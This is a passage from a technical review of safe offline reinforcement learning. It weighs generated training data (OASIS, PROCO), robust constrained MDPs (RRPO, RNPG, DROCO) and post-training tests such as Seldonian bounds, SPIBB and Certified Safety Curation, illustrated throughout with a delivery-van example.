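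For training, OASIS cuts the log into stretches of 32 consecutive states and adds noise to them. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy states and the stretch's total reward and cost. In a quarter of cases, OASIS hides these totals, so the network also learns what driving looks like regardless of reward and cost.

To generate a stretch, OASIS takes a real starting state from the log, fills the next 31 states with noise, and removes the noise in 20 steps while holding the starting state fixed. At each step it makes one noise prediction with the desired totals, ε_target, and one without them, ε_none, and combines them as

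ε_none + w(ε_target − ε_none), with w = 2.

Setting w to 1 would give the ordinary prediction for the desired totals, and setting it to 2 doubles the push towards them. The desired cost depends on κ, and the engineers choose the desired reward after looking at its range in the log.

This produces states without actions, rewards or costs. An *inverse dynamics model* estimates the action that led from each state to the next, and two more learned models label each step with a reward and a cost. BCQ-Lag then trains on the generated data. Because it tends to stay close to its training data, this moves its policy towards low-cost, high-reward driving. In tests on tempting datasets, the resulting policies kept their average cost within the limit on all six tasks.

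### What the OASIS theorems guarantee

Yao and colleagues first bound how much a mismatch in the data can matter. They measure mismatch by total variation distance, D_TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If V_c is a policy's expected discounted cost, then

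|V_c(π) − V_c(π*)| ≤ (2C_max / (1 − γ)) × [D_TV(d_data, d*) + E D_TV(π, π*)].

Here C_max is the largest cost of one step, d_data and d* are the distributions of states in the data and under π*, and the last term is the average distance between the two policies' actions in the states that π* visits.

With γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, the factor in front is 200. If the policies choose identical actions and the state distributions differ by 0.05, the bound allows an error of 10, so a policy could have a cost of 30 when π* has a cost of 20. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is uninformative because it allows an error of 100, the largest discounted cost any policy can have. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for costs between 0 and C_max. Without it, a distance of 0.05 allows an error of 5, and the bound becomes uninformative at a distance of 1.

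One step in the proof needs more support. The bound uses the states in the dataset, although the states that matter are those the learned policy visits. Yao and colleagues justify the substitution by stating that the learned policy's states generally lie between the data and π*. This assumption fails if the policy drifts into states found in neither, which is the extrapolation problem that offline methods are supposed to control.

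Their second theorem bounds how far a policy trained on generated data can exceed the limit:

V_c(π) − κ ≤ (2C_max / (1 − γ)) × [Õ(ε_score √K) + C + √(ε_inv/2) + √(ε_reg/2)],

where K is the number of denoising steps and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The terms are as follows:

- ε_score measures how badly the diffusion model reproduces the states that π* visits, given the best choice of target cost and reward. Measuring it requires π*.
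- C depends on the distribution of those states, its smoothness and K. It also requires π*, and in the printed proof part of it grows with √K, so it does not vanish even if every learned model is perfect.
- ε_inv is the KL divergence between the actions from the inverse dynamics model and those of π*, averaged over the states that π* visits. It requires π* too.
- ε_reg is the KL divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour in the generated data. As defined, it is an average over generated states, so engineers can estimate it without π*.

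However, the proof averages ε_reg over the states that π* visits, so an estimate from generated states does not strictly fit the theorem. The requirement is also hard to meet, because keeping the possible violation to 10 in the example above means the four terms must add up to at most 0.05. Even if the other three were zero, ε_reg could be at most 0.005.

The bound contains no term for errors in the learned cost labels. If the generated driving closely matches π* and the policy copies it well, the labels hardly matter. But when the match is poor, BCQ-Lag relies on the labels to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and the theorem doesn't bound the harm from wrong labels. A company with only its logs could not calculate the bound for its own policy.

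### Generating the accidents that a careful log lacks

Some logs, by contrast, contain no violations because the people collecting the data intervened before anything went wrong. But these logs may contain states from which a violation would have been unavoidable without the intervention, such as a robot sliding towards an obstacle just before an operator lifts it away. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that existing methods treat these states as safe. FISOR, for example, would assign h = −1 to every state in such a log, so its hazard estimate would be −1 everywhere and it would mark every state as feasible.

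PROCO gets the missing information from a written description of the hazard. A large language model turns the description into a cost function, with instructions to count near misses as unsafe. PROCO then checks the function against real data. The function must flag every example in a set of up to 100 recorded unsafe ones, if any exist, and between 10% and 30% of the safe states. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

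In one task, a robot has to push a box while staying at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not touching pillars. The first function flagged states within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which included only 2% of the safe states. The second used thresholds of 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40% of them, and the third used 0.45 and 0.6. In another task, a walking robot has a speed limit, but the data include its speed only at the end of each time step, so they can miss violations within a step. A 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe examples, and the language model eventually raised the margin to 15%.

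PROCO also trains seven dynamics models on the log to predict the next state, and keeps the best five. Starting from logged states, it uses the current policy to choose an action, adds noise, and predicts the outcome. It counts the outcome as unsafe if any of the five predictions is unsafe. PROCO keeps only the simulated sequences that contain a violation and uses them to train the hazard critic. The reward critic and the policy learn only from the original log.

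PROCO simulates only one step by default because prediction errors accumulate. Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on the estimated hazard of an infeasible state, and the bound's allowance for model error grows with the number of steps to the violation. Counting near misses as violations reduces that number.

### How well generated accidents work

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting aside 100 unsafe examples per task to check the cost functions. They added PROCO to FISOR, to the latent safety-constrained approach of Koirala and colleagues (LSPC), and to CAPS, which proposes several actions and picks a rewarding one that meets the cost limit. Normalised cost here is the cost per episode divided by 10.

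| Base method | Mean normalised cost, alone → with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Costs fell sharply, but the policies also lost at least half their reward. Nor did costs fall in every case. On the walking robot's task, adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83, although it lowered FISOR's. On Hopper, it raised LSPC's cost from 2.19 to 5.86.

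PROCO also helped methods that limit average cost, but not enough. It cut CPQ's mean cost from 17.58 to 4.33 and BCQ-Lag's from 8.66 to 3.08. PROCO still helped when Xue and colleagues restored 10% of the real unsafe data to the log. FISOR alone had a mean cost of about 7, while FISOR with PROCO stayed near 0.75. When they restored all the unsafe data, adding PROCO improved safety but reduced reward.

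FISOR's mean cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27 with the written cost function but no simulated accidents, and to 1.01 with simulated accidents but the original labels on the log. Either part alone therefore accounts for most of the full method's benefit, and both use the written cost function. Without the instruction to count near misses, the cost was 1.51, and without the checks against real data it was 1.45. A company with no recorded accidents could still check how many safe states the function flags, but not whether it detects real violations.

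The dynamics model matters most when PROCO simulates further ahead. The mean cost rose from 0.60 to 0.87 with two steps and to 4.41 with five. Nearly all of the five-step increase came from the 12 navigation tasks, where the dynamics are hard to learn. Their average rose from 0.79 to 6.18, while the average for the five speed-limit tasks barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.18. A longer simulation produces more invented accidents, but these don't necessarily make the policy more cautious. If the predictions are wrong, the hazard critic marks the wrong places as dangerous, and the policy may choose a dangerous action over a safe one.

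### The objection that generated data inherit the log's faults

A model trained on a driving log can recombine what the log contains, but it can't provide new information about road conditions where nobody has driven. Critics can therefore object that generated data hide the gaps in a log without filling them.

Generated data could undermine pessimism. In Li and colleagues' example algorithm, the penalty on an action shrinks the more often it appears in the data. If a generator produces 10,000 copies of a manoeuvre that no driver ever made, its penalty becomes as small as that for a manoeuvre drivers made 10,000 times. The algorithm cannot distinguish generated data from recorded data unless the engineers keep the two separate.

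Targeting high reward and low cost can also concentrate errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 logged trips are fast and reckless, and a faulty sensor records five of these as clean. Another five trips really are fast and clean. Only 0.5% of the log is mislabelled, but half the trips recorded as fast and clean are reckless. A generator conditioned on fast, clean driving will learn from all ten. Reckless trips that incur no cost by luck cause the same problem even when every label is correct.

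Fixing the starting state creates a further risk for OASIS. If the diffusion model starts from a van doing 80 km/h ten metres behind a stationary lorry and is conditioned on zero cost, it may generate a smooth stop that no brakes could achieve. The inverse dynamics model returns an action for any pair of states, so it might label the stop as hard braking, and the cost model might label it as safe because the generated states contain no collision. The policy would then learn that braking from that starting state prevents a crash.

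Yao and colleagues mainly answer that generating data moves the dataset closer to good driving, and that their theorem bounds the resulting violation if the learned models are accurate enough. Starting from real states and generating only short stretches also limits how far the generated driving can stray. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding all violations is still difficult when the original demonstrations are poor.

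The case for PROCO is stronger because its written hazard description adds information that the log lacks. It also uses simulated data only to warn of danger. A false warning usually lowers reward, whereas a false example of safe driving can cause a crash. When Xue and colleagues also trained the reward critic and policy on the simulated data, the mean cost hardly changed, at 0.58, but the mean reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

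They also offer a theorem that, for any logged state, adding PROCO either leaves the estimated hazard at least as high as before or marks the state as infeasible, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. They conclude that PROCO will not make a policy less safe by underestimating hazards. They accept that an inaccurate model may flag safe states or miss infeasible ones, but argue that the policy would still be no less safe than without PROCO.

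The theorem doesn't establish that much, because it concerns estimates at logged states, while safety depends on what the policy does with those estimates and on the states it reaches. The higher costs on the walking robot's task show that the policy can become less safe in practice. The proof also treats expectiles as quantiles, which behave differently. For example, if one 2 in the values −3, 2 and 2 changes to 0.5, the median (a quantile) stays positive, at 0.5, but the mean (an expectile) falls from 0.33 to −0.17. In PROCO, a sign change like this would turn an infeasible state into a feasible one.

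The written description has limits too. Xue and colleagues note that PROCO can't use a hazard that the recorded observations don't reveal, and that the language model may make mistakes despite the checks. They suggest involving people in the process, but someone still has to think of the hazard and describe it.

Neither OASIS nor PROCO learns about changes that happened after the data was recorded, so the accidents PROCO generates from a log of driving on dry roads do not include those that ice would cause.

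## The case for training against changed environments

On the third view, the environment may have changed by the time a policy is deployed, so the policy should have to meet its cost limit in every environment that engineers consider plausible. Ice, for example, changes what happens when a car brakes. The log covers braking thoroughly, but only on dry roads, so neither pessimism nor more dry-road trips would protect against ice.

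*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses diabetes treatment as its test case, notes that standard safe methods do not deal with changes in transition dynamics at deployment. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because the real environment differs from the training environment.

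### A cost limit for a set of worlds

Wang and colleagues replace the single transition model of the CMDP with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of models that the policy might meet. The resulting problem, a *robust constrained MDP*, is to

maximise min_P E_P[R(τ)] subject to max_P E_P[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where the minimum and maximum run over all models P in 𝒫, and E_P is the average over episodes in the world that P describes. A policy that meets this constraint meets the ordinary limit in every world in the set.

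Engineers usually build the set around a *nominal model*, which is their best estimate of the transition probabilities. For each state–action pair, the set includes every distribution over next states within a distance ρ of the nominal one. If they measure distance by total variation, ρ is the maximum amount of probability that can move from some next states to others.

Suppose the van takes a bend at 60 km/h. The nominal model gives a 0.10 chance of a skid into a state with a future cost of 100, and no cost otherwise. The expected cost is 10, under a limit of 12. With ρ = 0.05, the chance of a skid can rise to 0.15, which raises the expected cost to 15 and violates the limit. At 50 km/h the nominal chance might be 0.06, which gives an expected cost of 6, or 11 in the worst case. Both the ordinary and the robust CMDP therefore allow 50 km/h, but only the ordinary one allows 60 km/h.

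The choice of distance also matters. In this example, moving 0.05 of probability corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.012, but KL divergence becomes infinite when a model gives some probability to an outcome that the nominal model rules out. If engineers estimate the nominal model by counting outcomes in a log without skids, a total variation set around it can include models with skids, but a KL set cannot, however large its radius.

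### The robust Bellman update

A policy's worst-case future cost, V_c(s), satisfies

V_c(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s, a) + γ max_p Σ_s′ p(s′) V_c(s′)],

where the maximum runs over the next-state distributions p that the set allows for that state and action. The reward version has a minimum in place of the maximum. Under total variation, the maximum is easy to find: take ρ of probability from the cheapest outcomes and give it to the most costly one, as on the bend.

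The update assumes that the imagined opponent, called nature, picks the worst case for each state–action pair independently. A set with this property is *(s, a)-rectangular*. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that without some such structure, computing a policy's worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

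Letting each transition probability vary independently can exaggerate the danger, however. Suppose a route has ten bends, each with a 0.01 chance of a skid that costs 100, so the expected cost is 10. A leaking pipe might ice over any one bend and raise its chance of a skid to 0.03, so the true worst-case expected cost is 12. A rectangular set that allows this increase on each bend must also allow it on all ten at once, which raises the worst case to 30. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) criticises rectangular sets for this reason.

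Ordinary offline pessimism is a special case of this framework. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic form of it is equivalent to a robust MDP that assigns the lowest possible reward to every state–action pair outside the dataset. The uncertainty set of this robust MDP contains no alternatives for pairs inside the dataset, so it doesn't cover the changes that ice makes to those pairs.

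### Why a single multiplier can fail

Heavy traffic slows a van, which lowers both its reward and its speeding cost, while empty roads raise both. The worst environment for reward may therefore be a good one for cost. The ordinary Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into one score and solves a single problem. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, explain that the worst case for this combined score need not be the worst case for either reward or cost.

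A multiplier can fail even when the algorithm computes the two worst cases separately. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct a two-state example that could represent a rule on inspecting a van. In each period the van is either on the road, where it earns 1 unit of reward, or in the workshop, where it earns 1 unit of safety credit. From the road, the policy can request an inspection, which the workshop grants with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The van then returns to the road. The worst case for reward is a probability of 0.75, and the worst case for safety credit is 0.25.

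Let γ be 0.5, and require a worst-case credit of at least 0.1. (Ma and colleagues set the requirement at 1, which no policy in the example can reach.)

| How often the policy requests an inspection | Worst-case reward | Worst-case credit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 42% of the time | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Always | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The best policy that meets the requirement asks 42% of the time, but it doesn't have the highest combined score at any multiplier λ. When λ is below about 2.45, never asking scores highest, and when λ is above that, always asking does. At 2.45 those two tie at 1.755, while the 42% policy scores 1.727. The difference between the value the Lagrangian gives and the best achievable reward is the *duality gap*. In an ordinary CMDP, where the workshop's probability is known, all three policies tie at the right multiplier and the gap is zero, which is called *strong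 duality*.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to mixtures of policies. In an ordinary CMDP, any mixture of two policies can be matched by a single policy that divides its time between states in exactly the same way. In the robust problem, each policy has its own worst-case environment, so such a policy may not exist. Ma and colleagues discuss earlier work that restores strong duality by drawing a policy at random before each episode. In the van example, the van would never ask on 55% of trips and always ask on the other 45%, which gives a credit of 0.1 and a reward of 1.755. This meets the requirement on average, although more than half the trips include no inspection.

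### Algorithms without a multiplier

At each iteration, Ma and colleagues' algorithm, rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO), estimates the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value for each constraint. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a set tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to better satisfy that constraint, regardless of the effect on reward. If the policy meets every constraint and matches the best reward so far, RRPO stores it and updates the reward target. If only the reward falls short, RRPO updates the policy to increase it.

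RRPO needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to find a policy whose gap from the best one is at most ε plus an error term. This term is proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation distance between two of its models. The same term applies to the constraint, so a wider set covers more environments but allows a larger violation in them. Ma and colleagues left the term out of an earlier version and added it after reviewers found the mistake.

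Ganguly and colleagues' 2025 method, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), writes the objective as a loss, divides it by a large constant, and minimises the larger of the result and the worst constraint violation. If the best policy stays under the limit by a known margin ξ, RNPG finds a policy with no violation in about 1/(ξ²ε²) iterations. This condition is demanding because the most rewarding policy usually reaches the limit. Without a known margin, RNPG takes about 1/ε⁴ iterations and its policy may exceed the limit by up to ε.

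An earlier approach, *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024), turns the objective into one more constraint and uses binary search to find the best target a policy can meet. Ganguly and colleagues report that RNPG ran about two to six times as fast as this approach on four small problems, and warn that binary search can fail when the worst-case estimates are noisy. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) addresses systems that run continuously, where the limit applies to long-run average cost.

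All of these methods may search too narrow a class of policies, according to *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025). Suppose each trip has two stops and must include one inspection on average. The first stop is equally likely to be an inspection or a paid delivery, and the policy chooses the second. A policy that remembers the first stop can choose the other kind, so every trip has one of each. A policy that sees only the current stop must choose at random. If the probabilities at the first stop can shift by 0.05 either way, this policy has to choose inspection 55% of the time, and its worst-case average falls to 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 deliveries.

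Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining requirement to the state, much as CDT receives its remaining cost budget. Their algorithm needs on the order of |S||A|H⁵/ε² samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, and ε is the tolerance. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and a tolerance of 1, that is 10¹⁴ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

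### What a fixed dataset can support

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, sort results on robust learning by where the data come from. Some methods need a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a sampled outcome for any requested state and action. Others learn by interacting with the training environment, and a third group learns from a fixed dataset.

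Ganguly and Ghosh's bound needs a generative model. RRPO collects new trajectories with each policy it tries, and RNPG assumes a nominal model and a procedure that computes worst-case values. None of these guarantees applies to a company that has only logged data. The company could estimate a nominal model from that data, but the uncertainty set would have to cover the model's errors as well as any later change in the environment.

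Robust guarantees from fixed datasets exist for reward alone. Ganguly and Ghosh call learning without a simulator an open question even in this setting, but He and colleagues list several such results. All of them assume that the data cover the relevant states well enough, including states that become common only after the change. If the van spends one step in 10,000 skidding on dry roads and one in 100 on ice, the log contains few examples of a situation that the van will now meet often. He and colleagues prove that, for learners that interact with the training environment, the task can become exponentially hard when there is no bound on the ratio of the new frequency to the old one.

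Software for the combined problem is also scarce. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust methods in one library. Its offline methods have no cost limit, and its two methods for robust safety, RAMU and SPiDR, learn online.

### DROCO: mixing data from two worlds

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, work from fixed datasets, though without a cost limit. They assume a small *target* dataset from the system that the policy will control and a large *source* dataset from a related one, such as an imperfect simulator. Their method, DROCO, uses a *robust cross-domain Bellman operator*, which gives the reward critic a different target for each dataset:

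- For a target transition, it is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), as in ordinary offline learning.
- For a source transition, it is r + γ min max Q(s̄, a′), where the minimum runs over all states s̄ within a distance ρ of the recorded next state s′.

In both cases the inner maximum includes only actions that the behaviour policy might take. If the simulated van stops after 30 metres and ρ is 2 metres, the critic uses the least valuable stopping point between 28 and 32 metres.

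Qiao and colleagues derive this rule from an uncertainty set based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move on average. They state that the two are equivalent, which holds if no outcome can move by more than 2 metres. But a limit of 2 metres on the average distance also allows a 2% chance of stopping 100 metres late. The rule therefore protects against a small change in every outcome, but not against a small chance of a very different one, such as the extra skids on the bend.

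This rule has two proven guarantees. If ρ is large enough to include every next state that could occur in the target system, the critic does not overestimate the value of source transitions. If ρ is larger still, the extra distance protects against later changes in the target system. But a larger ρ also lowers the value estimates, and a simulator that differs greatly from reality would need a very large ρ.

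In practice, DROCO therefore replaces the fixed distance with several dynamics models trained on the target data. Suppose the next state in the simulator is worth 50, and three models of the real van predict states worth 47, 44 and 41. DROCO subtracts β × (50 − 41) from the simulator's value. Setting β to 1 gives 41, the lowest prediction, and a larger β makes the policy more cautious. However, models trained on the same data disagree mostly where data are scarce. If the target log covers dry roads well, the models would all predict the same braking distance on those roads, and none would predict the distance on ice.

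DROCO also has no cost critic and no κ, and its tests under changed dynamics measure reward. Extending it to safety would require using the highest predicted cost for source transitions, and the worst case for cost can differ from the worst case for reward. The extension would also have to account for possible changes in the target transitions, which DROCO uses without adjustment.

### The objection that the size of the set is a guess

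On the bend, ρ = 0.02 gives a worst-case cost of exactly 12, which passes, and ρ = 0.05 gives a violation. The logged data provide only part of the basis for choosing ρ. If drivers took the bend 400 times and skidded 40 times, the standard error of the estimated chance is 0.015, so a ρ of about 0.03 would cover most of the sampling error. Recording more trips reduces that error, but trips on a dry road can't be used to determine how slippery the bend will be in January.

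Supporters can reply that ordinary training also rests on a guess, that ρ is zero. Specifying a set at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it. Engineers can also draw on evidence from outside the log, such as brake tests on wet and icy surfaces. This is a good answer where such tests exist, but without them the guarantee depends on the guess being right.

He and colleagues describe an alternative that removes the boundary. It considers every possible world but adds a penalty of β times each world's distance from the nominal model, so distant worlds count for less. They define this for reward. If it were applied to cost, a policy that passes at κ would have a cost of at most κ + βD in a world at a total distance D over the trip. The guarantee would weaken gradually with distance instead of ending at the edge of a set, but engineers would have to guess β instead of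 ρ.

Ganguly and colleagues (2026) object to any fixed set because other people react to what a policy does. For example, an aggressive merge may provoke another driver into blocking the lane. They overstate the problem for rectangular sets, whose worst case already depends on the van's action. But a driver's refusal to yield changes the environment greatly at only a few moments, and a single ρ large enough to include it would be far too large elsewhere. Ganguly and colleagues instead treat the other drivers as a second policy that works against the van. Their algorithm learns by running the two policies together over many episodes, which requires a simulator or a test track.

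### The objection that large sets make policies timid

The delivery company counts a collision as a cost of 1,000, and its cost limit κ is 20. If a trip lasts 300 steps and a total variation set with ρ = 0.001 allows a collision from any state, the worst-case chance of a collision is at least 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, and the expected cost is about 260. No policy that drives at all can meet the limit, so the van stays in the depot. Meeting the limit would require a ρ below about 0.00007, which is much too small to represent ice.

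A natural objection is that this set describes worlds nobody considers plausible. Engineers can instead define worlds by a few physical quantities, such as friction and load, which affect the whole route together. Ma and colleagues do something similar in one of their tests, varying only the strength of gravity. Linking the states this way removes the independence that the robust Bellman update needs, so the best policy becomes harder to find. Checking a finished policy is still simple if the list of worlds is short and the company has a simulator it can trust for each one. For example, 50 worlds need only 50 ordinary evaluations.

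Sometimes no policy meets the limit even in a realistic set of worlds. The company can then narrow the set by restricting where and when the van drives, for example by keeping it off the road when it's below freezing.

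## The case for testing and guarding the finished policy

The fourth view relies mostly on safeguards outside the policy, such as keeping the van in the depot when it's below freezing, which limits the policy's use without changing it. Its supporters argue that a training method alone is not enough reason to trust a policy, because the guarantees from training depend on quantities that a company can't measure. The OASIS bound requires the optimal policy, and robust training requires a radius ρ that someone has to guess. A test on trips held back from training needs neither, and it works the same way whichever method produced the policy. A guard can then correct mistakes that the test missed.

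### The Seldonian test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general framework for building such a test into a learning algorithm. They call these algorithms *Seldonian*, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and a tolerance δ, and the algorithm's probability of returning a policy that behaves this way must be at most δ. For the delivery company, undesirable behaviour is an expected cost above κ.

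*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the framework to language models, describes the usual design. For the van, it has four steps:

1. Split the log at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to produce one candidate policy, by any method.
3. Use the test part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
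4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most κ. Otherwise, return no policy.

With δ = 0.05, an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the company tests 20 unsafe candidates in turn, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The third step is difficult because the logged drivers made the test trips, and the candidate would have driven differently. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to trips that the candidate would make more often than the drivers did. For n test trips, the estimate is

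Ĉ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ C(τᵢ), with wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_β(aₜ | sₜ),

where the product runs over all steps of trip i. A trip's probability also depends on how the road responds, but that part is the same for both policies and cancels. The estimator therefore needs no model of the road. It does need the drivers' action probabilities, and the drivers must have sometimes taken every action that the candidate might take.

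Suppose drivers took a shortcut on 20% of trips, with an average cost of 14, and the main road on the rest, with an average cost of 4. Their overall average cost was 6. A candidate policy takes the shortcut 80% of the time and otherwise drives as they did. Weighting each shortcut trip by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each main-road trip by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 gives an estimated average cost for the candidate of 0.2 × 4 × 14 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 4 = 12.

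Hoeffding's inequality turns this estimate into an upper bound by adding b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where b is the largest possible weighted cost. If the company counts only speeding, with a cost of at most 100 per trip, b is 400. With 10,000 test trips and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.9, so the bound is 16.9 and the candidate passes a limit of 20. With 1,000 trips, the margin is 15.5, which puts the bound above the limit, so the algorithm returns no policy. The weights in this example depend on a single choice, but on a real trip they multiply over hundreds of steps, which can make the margin far wider.

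*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges that strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. It recommends *quasi-Seldonian* algorithms, whose failure probability is only approximately δ or less. Such an algorithm might assume, for example, that the average weighted cost is normally distributed. If the weighted costs have a standard deviation of 40, the margin for 1,000 trips falls to about 2.1 and the candidate passes. But this approximation is least reliable when accidents are rare, because the weighted costs in a test set that happens to contain no accidents also have a small standard deviation.

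Either version of the bound applies only to the conditions that produced the test trips, so a pass on dry roads doesn't cover ice.

### Departing from a known baseline

A company that can't prove a new policy safe may still have a controller, or a group of drivers, whose track record it accepts. *Safe policy improvement* uses that existing behavior as a baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the goal as a policy whose expected reward is, with high probability, at most a small amount ζ below the baseline's. They note that guaranteeing a small ζ requires a prohibitive number of data points for every state–action pair.

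The algorithm safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) therefore changes the baseline policy only where the log contains enough data. It counts how often each state–action pair appears in the log. If a pair appears no more than a set number of times, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, SPIBB gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

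For example, suppose the drivers behind the tractor follow it 70% of the time, pull over 25% of the time and overtake 5% of the time, and the data contain only three cases of overtaking. With a threshold of seven cases, the new policy still overtakes 5% of the time and follows the tractor the other 95%. A pessimistic method would probably drop overtaking. SPIBB keeps it at its old rate because the drivers' overall results already include the effects of overtaking at that rate.

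"Safe" here means that the policy is unlikely to earn much less reward than the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues object that this does not limit how dangerous the policy can be. They cite an extension that adds limits on expected cost, but they propose using a shield instead.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applies the test earlier, to the trips that the policy will imitate. It also doesn't require the log to record a cost at every step. Instead, someone compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each pair, then judges whether the total cost exceeded the limit on each of 200 whole trips.

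The method trains a network V(s) on the comparisons to score each state. The model's probability that clip A is safer than clip B is 1/(1 + exp(V_B − V_A)), where V_A and V_B are the sums of the scores over each clip. The method then averages V over the states in each trip, keeps the trips whose average is above a cut-off, and trains a policy to imitate them.

The method uses the 200 labels to choose the cut-off. It starts with the top 15% of trips and tests the hypothesis that more than a share α of them are unsafe. If it rejects this hypothesis at level δ, it tries a lower cut-off, going no further than the top 70%. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut-off that passed. About 30 of the 200 labelled trips would fall in the top 15%, so with the main settings, α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the first test would pass only if at most 4 of those 30 were unsafe. If the first test fails,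 the method imitates a cautiously sized selection of high-scoring trips, marked as uncertified.

Haroon and Fleming prove that the probability of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe trips is at most 10%. They assume that the 200 trips are correctly labelled and drawn uniformly at random, without replacement, from the same log. Labelling the 200 most recent trips instead would invalidate the guarantee. The company must also fix the scores and the list of cut-offs before drawing the sample. The guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of V, so it still holds if the score is poor, though the company will get fewer certificates.

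The 10% limit on the chance of a wrong certificate, δ, applies across all draws of the sample, including those that produce no certificate. On the Ant task, the method issued a certificate in under 1% of repeated draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend also reporting the estimated certification rate. Dividing δ by this rate gives an upper bound on the chance that an issued certificate is wrong, so at a certification rate of 20% the bound is 50%.

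The tests cover 15 DSRL tasks. The first five in the table below are speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 20, and the others are navigation tasks with a limit of 25. The middle column shows the results of imitating only the trips that are truly within the limit, which requires a correct label on every trip. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Task | Imitating all trips | Imitating truly safe trips | Certified Safety Curation | Certificate |
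|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2596 / 106 | 2170 / 3 | 2124 / 3 | yes |
| Walker2d | 2698 / 10 | 2700 / 5 | 2661 / 1 | yes |
| Ant | 2876 / 175 | 2871 / 6 | 2499 / 1 | no |
| Hopper | 993 / 131 | 365 / 18 | 998 / 3 | no |
| Swimmer | 120 / 92 | 119 / 37 | 116 / 59 | no |
| CarGoal1 | 15.59 / 22.4 | 10.12 / 9.0 | 8.45 / 7.9 | yes |
| CarGoal2 | 6.00 / 38.5 | 3.71 / 16.4 | 3.65 / 19.4 | no |
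| PointGoal1 | 17.46 / 36.9 | 10.44 / 12.6 | 7.19 / 8.7 | yes |
| PointGoal2 | 14.97 / 76.6 | 7.09 / 21.4 | 6.17 / 20.8 | no |
| PointButton1 | 7.45 / 50.9 | 1.59 / 19.9 | −0.10 / 14.3 | no |
| PointButton2 | 11.68 / 66.6 | 5.95 / 32.9 | 4.38 / 28.4 | no |
| CarButton1 | −3.11 / 43.4 | 2.10 / 22.3 | 0.99 / 14.6 | no |
| CarButton2 | −4.10 / 45.2 | −1.09 / 22.3 | −0.91 / 19.1 | no |
| PointCircle1 | 52.5 / 156.0 | 36.0 / 4.7 | 33.2 / 17.5 | no |
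| PointCircle2 | 42.0 / 158.8 | 36.8 / 44.2 | 35.8 / 87.2 | no |

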